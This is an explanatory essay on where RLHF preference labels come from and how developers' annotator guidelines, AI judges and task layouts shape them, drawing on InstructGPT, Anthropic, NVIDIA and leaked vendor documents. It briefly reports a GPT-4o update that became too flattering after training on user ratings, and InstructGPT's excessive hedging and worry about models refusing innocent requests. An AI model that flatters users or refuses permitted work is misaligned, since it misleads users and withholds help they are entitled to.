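If ten thousand people each supply the same number of labels, their effective number is 10,000. At one stage of Anthropic's 2022 project, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Even if those 20 contributed equally, their squared shares alone would add up to 0.8²/20, or 0.032, so the effective number could not exceed about 31, however many other people supplied the rest. A project with ten thousand people could be as concentrated or far less so. A developer could calculate its effective number from payment records and publish it without naming anyone.

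### Labels from users

Users supply labels without being hired. ChatGPT and similar products let people mark an answer with a thumbs up or down, and ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better. Choosing between two answers produces a standard preference label from the person who wanted the answer. A thumbs up or down is harder to use because it rates one answer on its own. One solution is to train a model to predict the probability that an answer gets a thumbs up and use that probability as a score.

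OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew because the model had become too flattering. A developer that combines these ratings with other scores chooses how much weight to give each, and so controls how strongly users' preferences influence the model.

The developer's privacy settings affect whose conversations it can use. Consumer ChatGPT plans allow training on users' chats by default unless they opt out, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. OpenAI's help pages have also told users that if they rate an answer, the company may train on the whole conversation even if they have opted out. Anthropic told 404 Media that people review real chats only if the user has turned on a setting to help improve its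 models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. Within these limits, the labels come from users who choose to rate answers. Companies could compare these users with the rest, but they don't routinely publish such comparisons.

Project Lily combines the two human sources, since users write the prompts and contractors judge the answers. Unlike the InstructGPT contractors, Lily's reviewers also get a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include personal details and sometimes a location. This should help them guess what the user wanted, though it reduces the user's privacy. They are still guessing, and OpenAI's instructions influence which answers they reward.

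### How a model labels answers

In AI feedback, a judge model applies a written principle in place of an annotator. Take the user from Lambert's example who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, with one brisk answer and one kind one. The process could go like this:

1. A program puts the prompt, the two answers and a principle into one text. The principle might ask for the answer that is more considerate of the user's feelings. The text ends by asking whether answer A or answer B fits it better.
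2. The judge, like any language model, assigns a probability to each possible next word. Say the brisk answer is A and the kind one is B, and the judge gives 18% to "A", 54% to "B" and the rest to other words.
3. The program ignores the other words and rescales the two that matter, so the kind answer gets 54/72, or 75%.
4. Judge models often favour an answer because of its position, so the program swaps the two and asks again. This time the kind answer gets 65%.
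5. The average, 70%, becomes the label. The program can store it as it stands or round it to a plain win for the kind answer.

If the developer keeps the 70%, the reward model learns a gap of about 0.85 between the two scores, exactly as it would from 70 human votes out of 100. But the judge's 70% measures how strongly one model favours an answer, not how a group of people is divided, and asking the judge another hundred times would not add any people to the sample.

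Anthropic's researchers introduced this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They kept crowdworkers' labels for helpfulness, about 135,000 comparisons, and had a model produce about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness. Each harmlessness comparison used a principle picked at random from a list of 16. The researchers wrote the list themselves, in what they acknowledged was a fairly ad hoc way.

Google researchers then compared AI labels with human labels in *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), using summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on AI labels to those of a baseline model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. When people compared the two trained models directly, they chose each about equally often. The human labels came from the team that Stiennon and colleagues had trained, so the result is good evidence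 that a model can replace such a team on a narrow task. It doesn't test whether a model can stand in for a varied public on questions that divide people.

Companies now use models as judges well beyond such experiments. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Google's human raters at GlobalLogic seem to be training a system that could rate answers automatically, according to internal documents that WIRED saw and that Slashdot discusses in *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. Some supposedly human labels may also come from models, since OpenAI's vendors have dismissed contractors for using a model to do their work.

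People's preferences still shape the labels when a judge model replaces annotators. Whoever writes the principles, usually the developer's staff and occasionally members of the public, decides what should count, such as consideration for a user's feelings. But a short principle leaves most of the decision to the judge, which has to pick the more considerate answer based on what it learned from its training text and often from earlier preference labels. In one version of *Constitutional AI*, the judge was an assistant that Anthropic had already trained on its crowdworkers' labels for helpfulness. If those workers had tended to see longer answers as more caring, the judge could have passed that preference on to a new model without anyone writing it down as a principle.

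A judge model can also spread a quirk much further than a person could. An annotator who dislikes exclamation marks affects only the comparisons she makes, and others in the pool may like them. If a judge model is biased against exclamation marks, the bias can affect every label it produces. Developers can reduce the problem by using several judges, but models from the same company, or trained on similar text, may share the bias.

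### What developers disclose

When developers release a model, they publish a system card, a document on how they trained and tested it. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mentions all three sources: labelling services and paid contractors, users who agreed to share their data, and data generated by models. It adds that workers on outside platforms help with preference selection, and that Anthropic expects those platforms to pay fairly. It doesn't give the number of workers, their countries or the share of labels from each source.

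The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard run by academics at Stanford and other universities, checked in 2023 whether developers disclosed who employed their data workers, where those people lived, what they earned and what instructions they received. The ten companies it assessed satisfied 17% of the criteria on data labour. Transparency has not generally improved since then. The average score across all subjects fell from 58 out of 100 in the 2024 edition to about 40 in the 2025 edition, though the organisers also changed the companies and the criteria.

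Two laws now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. The European Union's AI Act has required this for new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must state on the European Commission's template whether they trained on users' interactions with the model and whether they used data generated by other models, so the template covers two of the three sources of labels in outline. It doesn't require the number or background of the annotators. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to describe the types of labels in their datasets. A company can satisfy that requirement by disclosing that it uses preference labels, without saying who made them.

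## What do developers tell annotators to prefer?

Annotators choose between answers, usually by rules that someone else wrote. Some developers publish their guidelines in research papers, and reporters have obtained others from vendors and employees. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish specifications for their models, which annotators may or may not see. These documents cover facts, style, safety and contested moral or political questions, and some leave far more to the annotator's judgment than others.

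### OpenAI's rules for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues reprint a long excerpt from the InstructGPT instructions, in which OpenAI asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It is clear, doesn't ramble, answers the question the user meant to ask even if they worded it badly, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful answer is accurate and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the model should correct the premise rather than say the matter is unclear. A harmless answer doesn't cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or the institutions people depend on.

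These goals can conflict, so OpenAI gave annotators a way to rank them. On most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. But annotators had to favour the more helpful answer if it met three conditions:

- It was much more helpful than the other answer.
- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task didn't seem to belong to a high-stakes area, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

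Suppose a user asks what to pack for a week's walking in Scotland. One answer gives a full list but slightly overstates the October rainfall, and the other lists only three sensible items. Under the exception, annotators should prefer the full list. If the user had asked how to combine two painkillers, the exception wouldn't apply, and even a small mistake in the fuller answer could lead annotators to prefer the other one. Annotators still had to decide what counted as "much" and "slightly".

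If two answers were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the people most affected by the task, or recorded a tie if they couldn't tell. For other borderline cases, OpenAI suggested they ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. Annotators can therefore use their own taste, but only their taste in customer assistants. People expect a customer assistant to be polite and careful, and they may want quite different qualities in a writing partner or a blunt friend.

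The excerpt comes from the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation, which put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. When annotators produced the training labels, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first. An annotator who followed the instructions both times could therefore have preferred one answer during training and the other in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues say they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but training for them would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. They left that for later because applications carry different risks and a model might learn to refuse innocent requests too.

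### What Anthropic left to its workers

Anthropic gave its workers more freedom. Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method, not to prescribe definitions, so they largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. But they told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest.

The workers also had a page of fuller instructions, which makes their freedom look narrower. Anthropic wanted the chatbot to help as a friend or subject expert would, showing empathy to someone in a difficult personal situation and answering practical questions concisely. It should be polite and friendly, admit uncertainty, and politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. Anthropic marked down an answer that made up a statistic about 70% of pet owners,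 and another in which the chatbot claimed to have asked its son Cody, an animal expert. The best answer recommended a slow, controlled introduction and professional help for serious problems.

Anthropic's rule on honesty was quite firm, but workers didn't always apply it. The instructions asked them to check specific claims, though the researchers didn't expect much fact-checking. Workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

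Anthropic gave less explanation of "harmful" and mostly left its meaning to the workers. Later in the project, however, the researchers sent their select workers a list of ideas for testing the model. One was to ask for vital information and treat factual errors in the reply as harmful. Many people would call such errors unhelpful, so this suggestion changed the meaning of "harmful".

The two companies also differed over who resolved conflicts between the goals. OpenAI wrote a rule and asked annotators to apply it. Anthropic collected labels for helpfulness and harmfulness in separate tasks, so workers seldom had to decide how much risk a useful answer was worth. That balance depended largely on how the researchers mixed the two sets of labels. Workers did not choose the ratio between the sets, which contain about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness across the paper's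 three batches.

Anthropic also told workers to pick a button near the middle of the scale when two answers were equally good or bad. It then excluded every comparison with the weakest available preference from its datasets. A worker's judgment that two answers were equal therefore had little chance of reaching the reward model.

### Rules about facts

Annotators need judgment even to apply factual rules, which should leave the least room for it, because they often have to choose between two answers that both contain errors. In the HelpSteer3 guidelines, which Wang and colleagues print in full, NVIDIA asks annotators to weigh the effect of the errors instead of counting them. If a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong should beat one that names England and gets both right.

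That example is easy because the user asked for only one fact. Choosing between two biographies would be harder if one had the wrong birthplace and the other had the wrong employer. NVIDIA lets annotators check claims with a search engine, but they can't use it to find out which mistake matters more to the reader.

Some instructions also specify which sources annotators may use. In July 2025, Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* described a spreadsheet from the vendor Surge AI that listed sources workers could use, such as Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and sources they could not, including the *New York Times* and Reddit. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reported that the file was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed it out.

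Anthropic said that it hadn't known about the spreadsheet and that the vendor had created it without Anthropic's involvement. If so, someone at Surge decided which sources to allow for a model that another company was building. A vendor might also ban a newspaper for fear of a copyright claim, in which case we couldn't infer from its absence from the approved list whether Surge considered it accurate. Like any leaked guidelines, the spreadsheet is evidence of what workers were supposed to do, but not of whether they did it or what Claude learned from their work.

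### Rules about style

HelpSteer3's guidelines for annotators are detailed, even on matters of style. Annotators first rated each of two answers from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. They then ranked the two, giving most weight to helpfulness, followed by correctness and clarity. They could call an answer "much better" only if it scored at least two points higher for helpfulness.

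NVIDIA didn't intend length and complexity to affect most rankings. Annotators could use them to choose between answers that were otherwise tied, and NVIDIA told them to lean slightly towards the shorter answer if they saw no difference. Even so, 31% of the annotators' written reasons contained a word related to length or detail, such as "concise", "longer" or "thorough". Some of these comments were probably about missing information, which the guidelines treat as a fault in correctness. But length may well have influenced annotators more often than NVIDIA intended.

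Some of the style rules contain assumptions about users. If someone writes in Chinese, NVIDIA's guidelines suggest taking two points off the chatbot's clarity rating for replying in English and four for replying in Japanese. NVIDIA reasons that annotators can assume the user is fluent in English. That may often be true of people who used ChatGPT in 2023, when users contributed these prompts, but it's a poor assumption about Chinese speakers in general, and annotators who know this have to ignore it.

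NVIDIA also told annotators how to word their explanations. They had to start with a set phrase naming the better response and avoid expressions such as "I think that". These rules suit annotators who apply a developer's standard or report evidence, two of the roles that Coyne distinguishes, but they would be strange for annotators hired to speak for the public.

Other style rules are about the chatbot's attitude to the user. Business Insider reported in 2025 that freelancers on Scale's Outlier platform had instructions to mark down "preachy" answers. In one project for Google, these included answers that judged the user, assumed bad intentions, pushed the user to change their mind or offered unsolicited opinions. One sample prompt asked whether it was worse to be homeless or to get the wrong sandwich. The guidelines treated a reply that called the comparison inappropriate as preachy.

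Few people enjoy a lecture from a chatbot, so the rule against moralising is appealing. But it leaves a lot to the annotator's judgment, because people tend to notice moralising most when they disagree with the moral. If a user asks for help hiding a purchase from their husband, one annotator may consider a suggestion to talk to him first good advice, while another calls it preachy. The rule is therefore partly about morals as well as tone. It also limits how far an annotator can reward an answer for challenging the user, even if she thinks the user needs it.

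### Limits on what the chatbot may do

In the InstructGPT project, OpenAI at first asked annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about what people would do with the answer. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the text was violent or denigrated a protected class. Many later safety rules are similarly specific.

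The most detailed leaked example is an 83-page document from Surge AI called "Updated Safety Guidance". Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) reports that the vendor had left it in a public Google Docs file, last updated on July 16, 2024. Its examples include three pairs of similar requests that a chatbot should treat differently:

| The chatbot should refuse | The chatbot may answer |
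|---|---|
| How do I break into an office building? | How do people break into office buildings? (in general terms) |
| Instructions for making a 3D gun | How manufacturers make guns, and how different kinds compare |
| An essay claiming that all gay people want to push "the gay agenda" | A good joke about gay people, if it isn't insulting |

The distinction in the first pair depends largely on a pronoun. This makes the rule easy to apply consistently, but a burglar could rephrase the question in seconds, and someone locked out of their own office gets a refusal. The third pair needs more judgement. Surge gives the example of a joke about straight and gay French fries, but people who agree that jokes mustn't be insulting can still disagree about which ones are.

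Surge told workers that most of its changes allowed chatbots to do more than before. It added that workers who marked answers as unsafe but personally thought they were fine might be misreading the rules or overthinking. This advice let workers use their own judgement to check whether they were being too strict, but it didn't help anyone who thought an allowed answer was dangerous.

Inc. lists Google and OpenAI among Surge's clients but doesn't name a client for this document. Futurism's retelling says that Surge's contractors train Anthropic's Claude, but that isn't evidence that these rules applied to Claude. After Inc. contacted Surge, the company took the document offline and said it was several years old and purely for internal research. The document may have been written years earlier, but someone was still editing it a year before Inc.'s report, and its introduction addresses workers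 about rules they were applying. This is hard to reconcile with Surge's description, although it's possible that no client's model was ever trained on the results.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which defined what the company's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. It allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

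Meta's standards also carried a note that acceptable answers weren't necessarily ideal or even preferable. The distinction matters for both leaks, because a safety limit determines which answers are allowed, not which of two is better. An annotator could accept an answer under Meta's standards and still rank it below a more sensible one. The standards are therefore better evidence of what Meta would tolerate, which was alarming in the case of children, than of what its annotators rewarded.

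Developers set very different limits, even for a common kind of request. The table below compares what they tell annotators to do when a user asks for medical advice.

| Guidelines | Treatment of medical advice |
|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, training labels | Put helpfulness first |
| Ouyang and colleagues, final evaluation | Put truthfulness and harmlessness first, with no exception for a much more helpful answer |
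| Bai and colleagues | Reward extra humility and encouragement to consult an expert |
| Surge's document | Never allow it, and use a stock reply that refers the user to a professional |
| Wang and colleagues | Flag the request and rate neither answer |

Suppose a user describes a mild rash, and the chatbot offers either a detailed explanation with some home remedies or a single sentence recommending a doctor. Annotators following OpenAI's training instructions would probably prefer the detailed answer, while those following Surge's would have to prefer the recommendation to see a doctor. HelpSteer3 would contain no label for this comparison.

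NVIDIA applied the same approach to requests for legal and financial advice and for unsafe content, whatever the user's purpose. Annotators don't rate a request from a novelist whose hero has to build a bomb in prison, or a request for a scene between a psychologist and a patient who self-harms. Annotators can't use their own judgment on these requests, but NVIDIA hasn't stated a preference either. A model trained only on this dataset would have to generalize from labels on other subjects to handle such requests, so a company that used the model would need to set limits in some other way.

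### Political and moral positions

In the InstructGPT project, annotators tagged about 1% of the prompts they checked for the reward model's training set as requests for a moral judgement, while about 8% asked for opinionated content. These shares are small, but on such prompts an annotator's background is most likely to affect her choice, and a developer's instructions are hardest to defend as a neutral standard of quality.

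xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its annotators unusually direct political instructions. Business Insider reported in February 2025 on internal training documents for the company's "tutors", who work on its chatbot Grok. xAI told them to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. It also listed subjects that Grok should avoid unless the user raised them, including racism, Islamophobia, antisemitism and political or climate activism.

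Several studies have found that chatbots lean left on political questionnaires, so a developer who wants a neutral model has good reason to ask annotators to look for that lean. But people disagree about what "woke" means, and a tutor who isn't sure will probably try to guess what her employer thinks. A rule that covers only one side's errors also gives her no reason to look for the opposite bias. Even if she worked carefully, her labels would then record xAI's view of where the political centre lies.

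Developers can take contested positions without mentioning politics. Surge's document requires chatbots to refuse to write an essay on "the gay agenda", while Meta's standards, according to Reuters, allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. An annotator who followed either set of rules would apply a position on free expression and discrimination that many people reject.

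Surge told workers that claims about AI taking over the world weren't a "dangerous content violation" and should be marked "Unrelated to Safety". The violation category was probably meant for answers that could help someone cause harm, which a prediction about AI doesn't do, whether or not it's correct. Inc. reads more into the rule, treating it as a statement that superintelligent AI is no cause for concern, and Thomas le Bonniec, a researcher on digital labour whom it interviewed, sees a "techno-solutionist" attitude in it.

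OpenAI's public Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, is more even-handed. It says models should not steer users towards a view and should describe the significant positions on a contested subject fairly. This avoids naming a side but leaves more to the annotator, who has to judge which positions are significant, how much space each deserves and whether the question is contested at all. Most people would agree that abortion is contested, but an annotator who finds it obvious whether a country should admit more refugees may see a balanced reply to that question as evasive.

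### Do the published specifications reach annotators?

When OpenAI released the first draft of the Model Spec in May 2024, it said it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and data labellers in RLHF. It had not yet used the draft this way, but had based parts of it on documentation from its earlier RLHF work. This is the clearest public link between a specification and the people who supply labels, but it is only a statement of intent, and OpenAI has revised the document several times since. An annotator may also work from much shorter project instructions that cover only a few of the Model Spec's rules.

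OpenAI said in the same announcement that it was working on ways for models to learn directly from the Model Spec. Later that year it described one such method, deliberative alignment, for its reasoning models. OpenAI trains the model to learn the text of the safety rules and apply them, and a judge model with access to the rules scores its answers. This method doesn't require annotators to write or label the answers.

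Anthropic intends its constitution mainly for Claude, which uses it to produce training data, so it is unclear whether the company's contractors also follow it. The document relies more on judgement than on fixed rules, apart from a short list of things Claude must never do. On political subjects, Claude is meant to be fair to different perspectives and, by default, to keep its opinions to itself, as most professionals do with the public. A contractor who received only these general principles would have about as much freedom as Anthropic's crowdworkers had in 2022, despite having much longer instructions.

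Annotators who follow a specification may have to choose an answer that the user wouldn't. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, instructions from a company that builds a product on OpenAI's model generally take priority over a user's. Suppose a cookware shop has told its chatbot to discuss only cooking, and a teenager asks it for help with an algebra problem. One answer solves the problem, and the other explains that the chatbot can only help with cooking. The teenager would almost certainly prefer the first, but an annotator who follows the Model Spec has to choose the second.

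## How much do instructions change the labels?

Detailed instructions can change labels a great deal. The clearest evidence comes from research on hate speech, where researchers gave randomly chosen groups different instructions for labelling the same posts. The evidence on chatbot answers is less direct, consisting mostly of deductions from developers' rules, OpenAI's suspicions about its own model, and studies of existing labels.

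### How one annotator could give opposite labels

Suppose a user asks for a short introduction to a talk about Marie Curie. Answer A is lively and ready to read aloud, but it wrongly calls her the first person to win a Nobel Prize (she was the first woman). Answer B is accurate but reads like a list of dates, so the user would have to rewrite it. An annotator spots the mistake and judges A somewhat more helpful and B clearly more truthful.

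Suppose a labeler finds answer A more helpful and answer B more truthful. InstructGPT's training instructions put helpfulness first, so she should choose A. Its evaluation instructions usually put truthfulness first, with an exception for low-stakes tasks where one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful. If A doesn't meet that exception, she should choose B, even though her opinion of the two answers hasn't changed.

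| Her opinion of A, compared with B | Label under the training rule | Label under the evaluation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat more helpful, clearly less truthful | A | B |
| Much more helpful, slightly less truthful | A | A |
| Less helpful and less truthful | B | B |

The two rules can produce different labels only when helpfulness and truthfulness favour different answers. InstructGPT's results suggest that many comparisons would come out the same way under both. OpenAI trained the model on labels that put helpfulness first, yet contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time in the final evaluation, which put truthfulness first. But GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked, a good reason to reject its answer under either rule. The choice of rule probably matters more when both answers are decent.

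This example is a deduction from the instructions, so it doesn't show how often real labels would flip. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the exact effect of different instructions and interfaces on the labels and the model needs more study.

### Did an instruction make InstructGPT hedge?

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT's habit of hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Annotators may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to score hedging highly. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result could not be predicted accurately. It listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns before mentioning that the pumpkin might break.

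This is plausible, since an annotator might reward caution about next year's house prices, where it is justified, and the reward model could then also favor caution in answers about pumpkins. But Ouyang and colleagues noticed the problem while using the model and picked the prompt to illustrate it. They don't compare InstructGPT with a model whose annotators never received that instruction, and annotators might have preferred cautious answers without it.

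Another of InstructGPT's faults was accepting false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training prompts with false premises, not to the instructions. Both this explanation and the earlier one are reasonable, but reading the model's answers isn't enough to confirm either.

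### Experiments on hate speech

Researchers can measure the effect of instructions by assigning them at random. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive instructions, which invite annotators' own views, from prescriptive instructions, which ask them to apply a given standard. The researchers split 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

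| Instructions | Agreement rate | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. If every post split a group in the same proportion, 73.9% agreement would mean that about three of the 20 people dissented each time. With detailed guidelines, fewer than one would have dissented.

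People who received the short definition disagreed about as often as those who gave their personal opinions, and there was no systematic difference in which posts divided them. Asking annotators to apply a standard therefore seems to achieve little unless the standard is spelled out. Crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 project received little explanation of what "harmful" meant, so their labels probably largely reflect their own ideas of harm. However, Röttger and colleagues studied tweets, not conversations with a chatbot.

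If the developer publishes detailed guidelines, outsiders can also see which view the labels are meant to express and argue with it. Annotators who follow a bad definition of hate speech can still agree perfectly, so agreement doesn't show that the guidelines are good. Guidelines might also produce less agreement when annotators compare chatbot answers than when they decide whether a tweet is hateful, because comparing answers may require weighing length, tone and several errors at once.

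The layout of the task can affect labels even when the definitions stay the same. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 917 people in the US to one of five layouts for labelling hate speech and offensive language in tweets. Everyone read the same tutorial, and three people labelled each of the 3,000 tweets in each layout.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
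|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The highest and lowest rates of hate speech labels differ by 6.7 percentage points, or nearly 600 of the roughly 9,000 labels collected with each layout. Annotators marked the fewest tweets when both questions were on one screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout because it takes the fewest clicks. Annotators who went through their whole batch twice marked each category less often when it came second, perhaps because they were tired.

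Kern and colleagues also trained separate classifiers on the labels from each layout, using the language model BERT, and the classifiers' predictions differed. On hate speech, agreement between pairs of classifiers ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Layout may not explain all of this variation. Different people labeled each version, and no two groups used the same layout, so it is unclear how much the classifiers would have differed anyway.

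Projects that collect preference labels also use different layouts. OpenAI's contractors ranked up to nine answers to a prompt, while NVIDIA's annotators scored two answers on correctness, clarity and other qualities before choosing between them. Scoring correctness before choosing might make annotators pay more attention to errors, but the hate speech experiment is only indirect evidence for that.

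### Do annotators copy the examples?

Guidelines usually contain worked examples, and people may learn more from these than the developer intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets of questions for testing language models, written by crowdworkers who had read instructions with examples. In the average dataset, 73% of the examples shared a pattern of wording, such as starting with "how long", and about 61% of the crowdworkers' questions had the same pattern.

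These similarities could have arisen because some tasks call for certain questions. To test this, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. In a task about the duration of events, "how long" appeared in 68% of questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. In a task about working out who or what a text refers to, 32% of questions written with examples asked for a name, compared with 8% of those written without. Only ten people took part, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both differences are large.

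People have more opportunity to copy examples when they write questions than when they choose between answers. But an annotator choosing between answers could still draw too broad a lesson from an example. In Anthropic's instructions, the best answer about introducing a dog to a cat suggested professional help for serious problems. An annotator who remembered this might reward any answer that told the user to see a professional, even for a minor problem.

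### What annotators decide for themselves

No set of guidelines settles every case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that an annotator has to interpret the request, work out how broad principles apply to it and decide which one matters most when they conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom "discretion" and compares it to a judge's. In its example, a user who feels tired and can't concentrate asks a chatbot why. One annotator might care most about accuracy, another about referring the user to a doctor and another about keeping the user calm, so even conscientious annotators could choose different answers.

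To measure discretion, Buyl and colleagues used 21 principles from an earlier project on writing rules for chatbots. They asked GPT-4o which of two answers fitted each principle better, and allowed it to choose neither. They did this for pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Each pair fell into one of these categories:

- **Agreement:** at least one principle favoured an answer, and none favoured the other.
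- **Conflict:** some principles favoured one answer and some the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favoured either answer.

Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In these cases, the annotator's choice shows which principle she put first, perhaps without realising it. If she regularly chooses helpfulness over caution, helpfulness has priority in the dataset even if no written rule says so.

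Even where the principles agreed, the human label contradicted them in 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The annotators weren't working from these 21 principles, so they may have had good reasons that aren't on the list. GPT-4o, which decided which answer each principle favoured, may also have misjudged some pairs. When Buyl and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose the better answer in Anthropic's data, it contradicted the agreed principles in only 0.65% of the pairs where it had a preference. That is unsurprising, since its choices were being compared with its own judgements of what the principles favoured.

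PKU-SafeRLHF allows a more direct comparison because it has separate labels for which answer is more helpful and which is safer. Where the principles agreed on the better answer, 20.0% of the helpfulness labels and 14.0% of the safety labels favored the other one. If both figures cover the same pairs, the two labels must differ on at least 6% of them. So the question annotators are asked can change the label even when one answer fits the principles better. But asking about safety instead of helpfulness is a bigger change than most guideline revisions.

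Discretion is only one reason why annotators disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the causes into the material, the task and the people, and notes that they interact. For example, an ambiguous prompt may divide people by background. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their results give some idea of how many disagreements a developer might settle by adding a rule. The rules in the last column are illustrations, not part of their study.

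| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | A rule that might settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% | Prefer the shorter answer if both cover the question |
| Layout | 20% | 32% | Use numbered lists only for steps |
| Vague request | 20% | 22% | Prefer an answer that asks what the user meant |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% | Hard to write without choosing a style for everyone |
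| Level of expertise | 10% | 10% | Assume that the user is a beginner |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | Check factual claims before choosing |

These figures come from small samples, and one disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues agreed only moderately with one another when they sorted the cases. The causes also depend on what is in the dataset. Different ways of refusing a request accounted for 20% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2.

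Most of the rules in the table would be easy to follow and would probably raise the agreement rate. But users would disagree as much as before about how long an answer should be. The rule about errors is different, because annotators who check the facts may agree because they found the same errors.

### Does more detail produce a better model?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tested how detailed the instructions for preference labels should be, using models rather than people as annotators. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored answers under six sets of instructions. The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs, trained the same smaller chatbot on each set of pairs with DPO, and averaged its results across five benchmarks.

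The chatbot scored 34.0 before this training. The score rose to 41.5 when Llama compared two answers without guidelines, and to 41.3 when it used general guidelines. When Llama also had to explain its choices, the chatbot scored 41.2 with general guidelines and 40.3 with detailed ones. The simplest method, in which Llama scored each answer separately without guidelines, produced the highest score, 43.5.

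He and colleagues conclude that instructions should be kept simple and rely on the annotator's own judgement. This may be good advice for similar models, but the detailed guidelines changed the result by less than one point, a difference that might not recur if someone repeated the training. Models also wrote those guidelines, so the guidelines may not have been very good.

Röttger and colleagues measured agreement in the hate speech experiment, while He and colleagues measured general performance, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. For example, a developer may tell annotators to mark down medical advice without expecting the chatbot to get better at maths. People and models may also respond differently to long instructions, since people can forget a rule or ask a colleague what it means, while Llama received the instructions again each time.

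### Why 63% and 73% don't settle the question

OpenAI wrote detailed rules for its 2022 project, and its contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In Anthropic's project the same year, Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers interpret the goals for themselves, and the workers agreed with researchers only about 63% of the time. Too many other things differed between the projects to attribute the ten-point gap to the instructions.

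OpenAI's figure measures agreement among contractors, while Anthropic's measures agreement between crowdworkers and researchers. Anthropic's workers chose the next reply in conversations they had started themselves, so they knew what they wanted, while the researchers judged as outsiders. OpenAI's contractors all judged as outsiders and ranked several answers at a time. Some of those answers may have been much worse than others, which makes agreement easier. OpenAI had also selected contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers, while Anthropic had selected workers mainly for how well they wrote.

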